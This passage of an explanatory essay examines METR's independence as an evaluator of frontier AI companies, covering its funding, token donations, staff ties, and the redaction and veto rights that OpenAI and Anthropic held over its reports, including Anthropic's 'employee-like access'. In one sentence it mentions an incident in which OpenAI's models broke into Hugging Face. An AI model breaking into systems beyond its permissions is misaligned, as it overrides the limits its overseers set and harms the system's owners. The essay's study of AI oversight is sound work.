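A rule that only set a minimum number of days for testing would not be enough. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that longer access means more hours of expert work. The usage limits that Axios described would reduce how much testing evaluators could do in that time, so a useful rule would also have to guarantee them enough capacity to run their tests. The rule would do more to address the dangers METR described if the testing period had to end before widespread internal use, instead of just before release. Companies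 would probably resist that more strongly, since it would delay their own use of the model as well as the public's.

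## Who pays METR, and who decides what it may publish?

Longer tests would help the public only if METR could criticise the companies it works with without losing income, and could publish what it found. According to METR's *About* page in late 2026, the organisation is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include The Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK AI Security Institute and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

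The companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text they charge customers for when a model is used. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that an evaluator that refuses cash but takes tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent, because tokens are the main product these companies sell. This slightly overstates the similarity to cash, since METR can't pay salaries in tokens and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them. But if a company stopped supplying tokens, METR would have to buy them or do less research, which gives the company some leverage.

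### Donations and personal ties

METR used to accept donations from people who worked at AI companies. In a fundraising appeal that seems to date from 2025, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this rule and the free use of models as examples of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also explained that METR needed the money because it competes for researchers with the AI companies, whose pay was rising fast.

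A ceiling of one half was generous, because it would have let people with a personal stake in the companies' success supply nearly half of METR's budget. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs, which presumably also rules out gifts from charitable funds that an employee advises.

The published rule doesn't mention investors, and Gyges thinks they remain a problem. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI nonprofits, and its own main funders have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges wrote that METR has mostly ended its ties to Coefficient Giving, but that it recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation,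 a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. Even if all of it counts towards the $71 million, it is about 14% of the total, so METR could probably survive without it.

Personal ties may matter more. METR disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the independence rules that bind accountants.

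METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in the reports they affect. It disclosed one in November 2026, in an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Readers could weigh the disclosure more easily if they could also see the evidence, but companies have often had a say in what evidence readers can see.

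### What companies could change or block

METR's publication terms have varied from one piece of work to the next, and they have not loosened steadily.

| Work | The company's power over the text | Outcome, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | Some detail removed, conclusions unchanged |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, November 2025 | Same as for GPT-5 | Conclusions unchanged |
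| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies could withhold their own non-public information but not veto the report | Some supporting detail removed without a note |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Same as for GPT-5 | Conclusions and tone unchanged |
| Claude Opus 5.5 summary, September 2026 | Anthropic could edit it | METR signed off the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor edits |
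| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence redacted |

When METR published its GPT-5 report, it described OpenAI's right of approval as an exception among its reports. The same terms applied to OpenAI's next two models in the table. METR attributed the terms to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared, so OpenAI gained more control over the text in exchange for giving METR better access.

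A METR researcher, Sato, later listed what METR had removed from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from the assurance checklist (its written questions to OpenAI), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report it sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

METR explained the legal position more fully for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not rule on conclusions about safety. METR says it made no changes it considered problematic, and it could freely publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing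 Role*, it had given a similar warning about its earlier work.

That legal right covers some of METR's most useful findings. Its conclusions about GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both relied partly on information that OpenAI had shared privately. Under terms like these, a company that shares more information with an evaluator can also block more of the evaluator's conclusions.

METR nevertheless defends the practice. It thinks it is reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, and it values learning technical details that the developer doesn't want to share more widely. It also thinks companies and evaluators can try new kinds of testing more easily without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

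Anthropic's rights have also been broad. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions after the company's comments. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 risk report. They expected METR's later work to have different terms.

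### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report using only the information they cleared. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR called a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements.

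METR also said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling anyone. An outsider therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted this in the report only if it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It therefore did not mention some removals of what it called "interesting pieces of color", even though these details had supported its main claims.

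METR admitted that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this had influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

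METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and nobody outside can check, though a careful editor might cut a weak and marginal claim anyway. The lack of comparisons between the four companies is a clearer loss, because a government or a customer might well want to know which one monitors its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions, but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

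### Employee-like access at Anthropic

The approach to transparency that METR published on 14 October 2026 deals with part of this problem. METR can say whether a company has used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed, though readers still don't see the removed evidence.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed to this kind of access in September, and Anthropic had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic could still require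 redactions, but Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that it could not veto the evaluators' conclusions.

Anthropic said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Among other things, Anthropic expects an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR struggles to meet that last condition because it can do this kind of work only with Anthropic's tools and data.

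The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work started on 12 August, before the announcement, and ran for eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

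METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

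The remaining evidence can't settle the question. It consists largely of scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's main analysis found that these scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. Under other reasonable assumptions, the figure ranges from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa adds that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR must therefore have chosen a figure near two partly because of evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen. METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

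Anthropic could drop parts of METR's work as well as redact material. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR disclosed this.

The access still brought out facts the public would otherwise have missed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*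 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Should the evidence be public?

Six weeks before the assessment came out, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued for publishing such evidence. Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, said it was premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because the companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, as scientists do.

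Cotra expected this to help competing companies, which rarely share details with each other in private, to copy safety measures that work elsewhere. Scientists outside the companies, who unlike employees have little to gain from going faster, could join the debate about safety standards. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator reported only a verdict, nobody could easily tell whether it had investigated well, and companies could choose friendly evaluators with little risk of being found out. If the evidence were published, outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant.

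She accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. She thought METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face came fairly close to her ideal, though METR had described its methods without sharing its prompts or code. The November assessment fell much further short of it.

The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for that kind of report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged in a post reported by the Associated Press that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them could worsen the danger METR was studying. The argument is much weaker for information about how a company monitors its agents or handles incidents, practices that Cotra hopes competitors will copy.

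It is also weaker when someone asks to see the evidence in private. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. The company refused to give the committee the unredacted version or the omitted information. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

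Byrne, in his reply of the same day and title (2026), accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Confidentiality alone is a poor reason to refuse his request. The committee could leak the material, but Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the same secrets.

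In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took a similar position on the American side. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report at all, and he urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

### Does voluntary access lead to self-censorship?

Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges called the comparison absurd, because a bank can't opt out of supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". A reader of the Frontier Risk Report drew a similar conclusion from METR's own admissions, commenting that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Gyges also doubted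 that an organisation of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands.

METR has conceded part of this. According to Bot Mutiny, the November assessment warned that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The decisions METR described in the Frontier Risk Report are therefore the best evidence that self-censorship happens, at least on minor points.

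METR does criticise companies on larger matters, and so far it has kept its access. In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used the model, but METR (2026) found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how the company had framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

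That counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, that a company will drop an evaluator after one bad review. It doesn't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major release, or what METR would be willing to write if it expected to lose access as a result. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.
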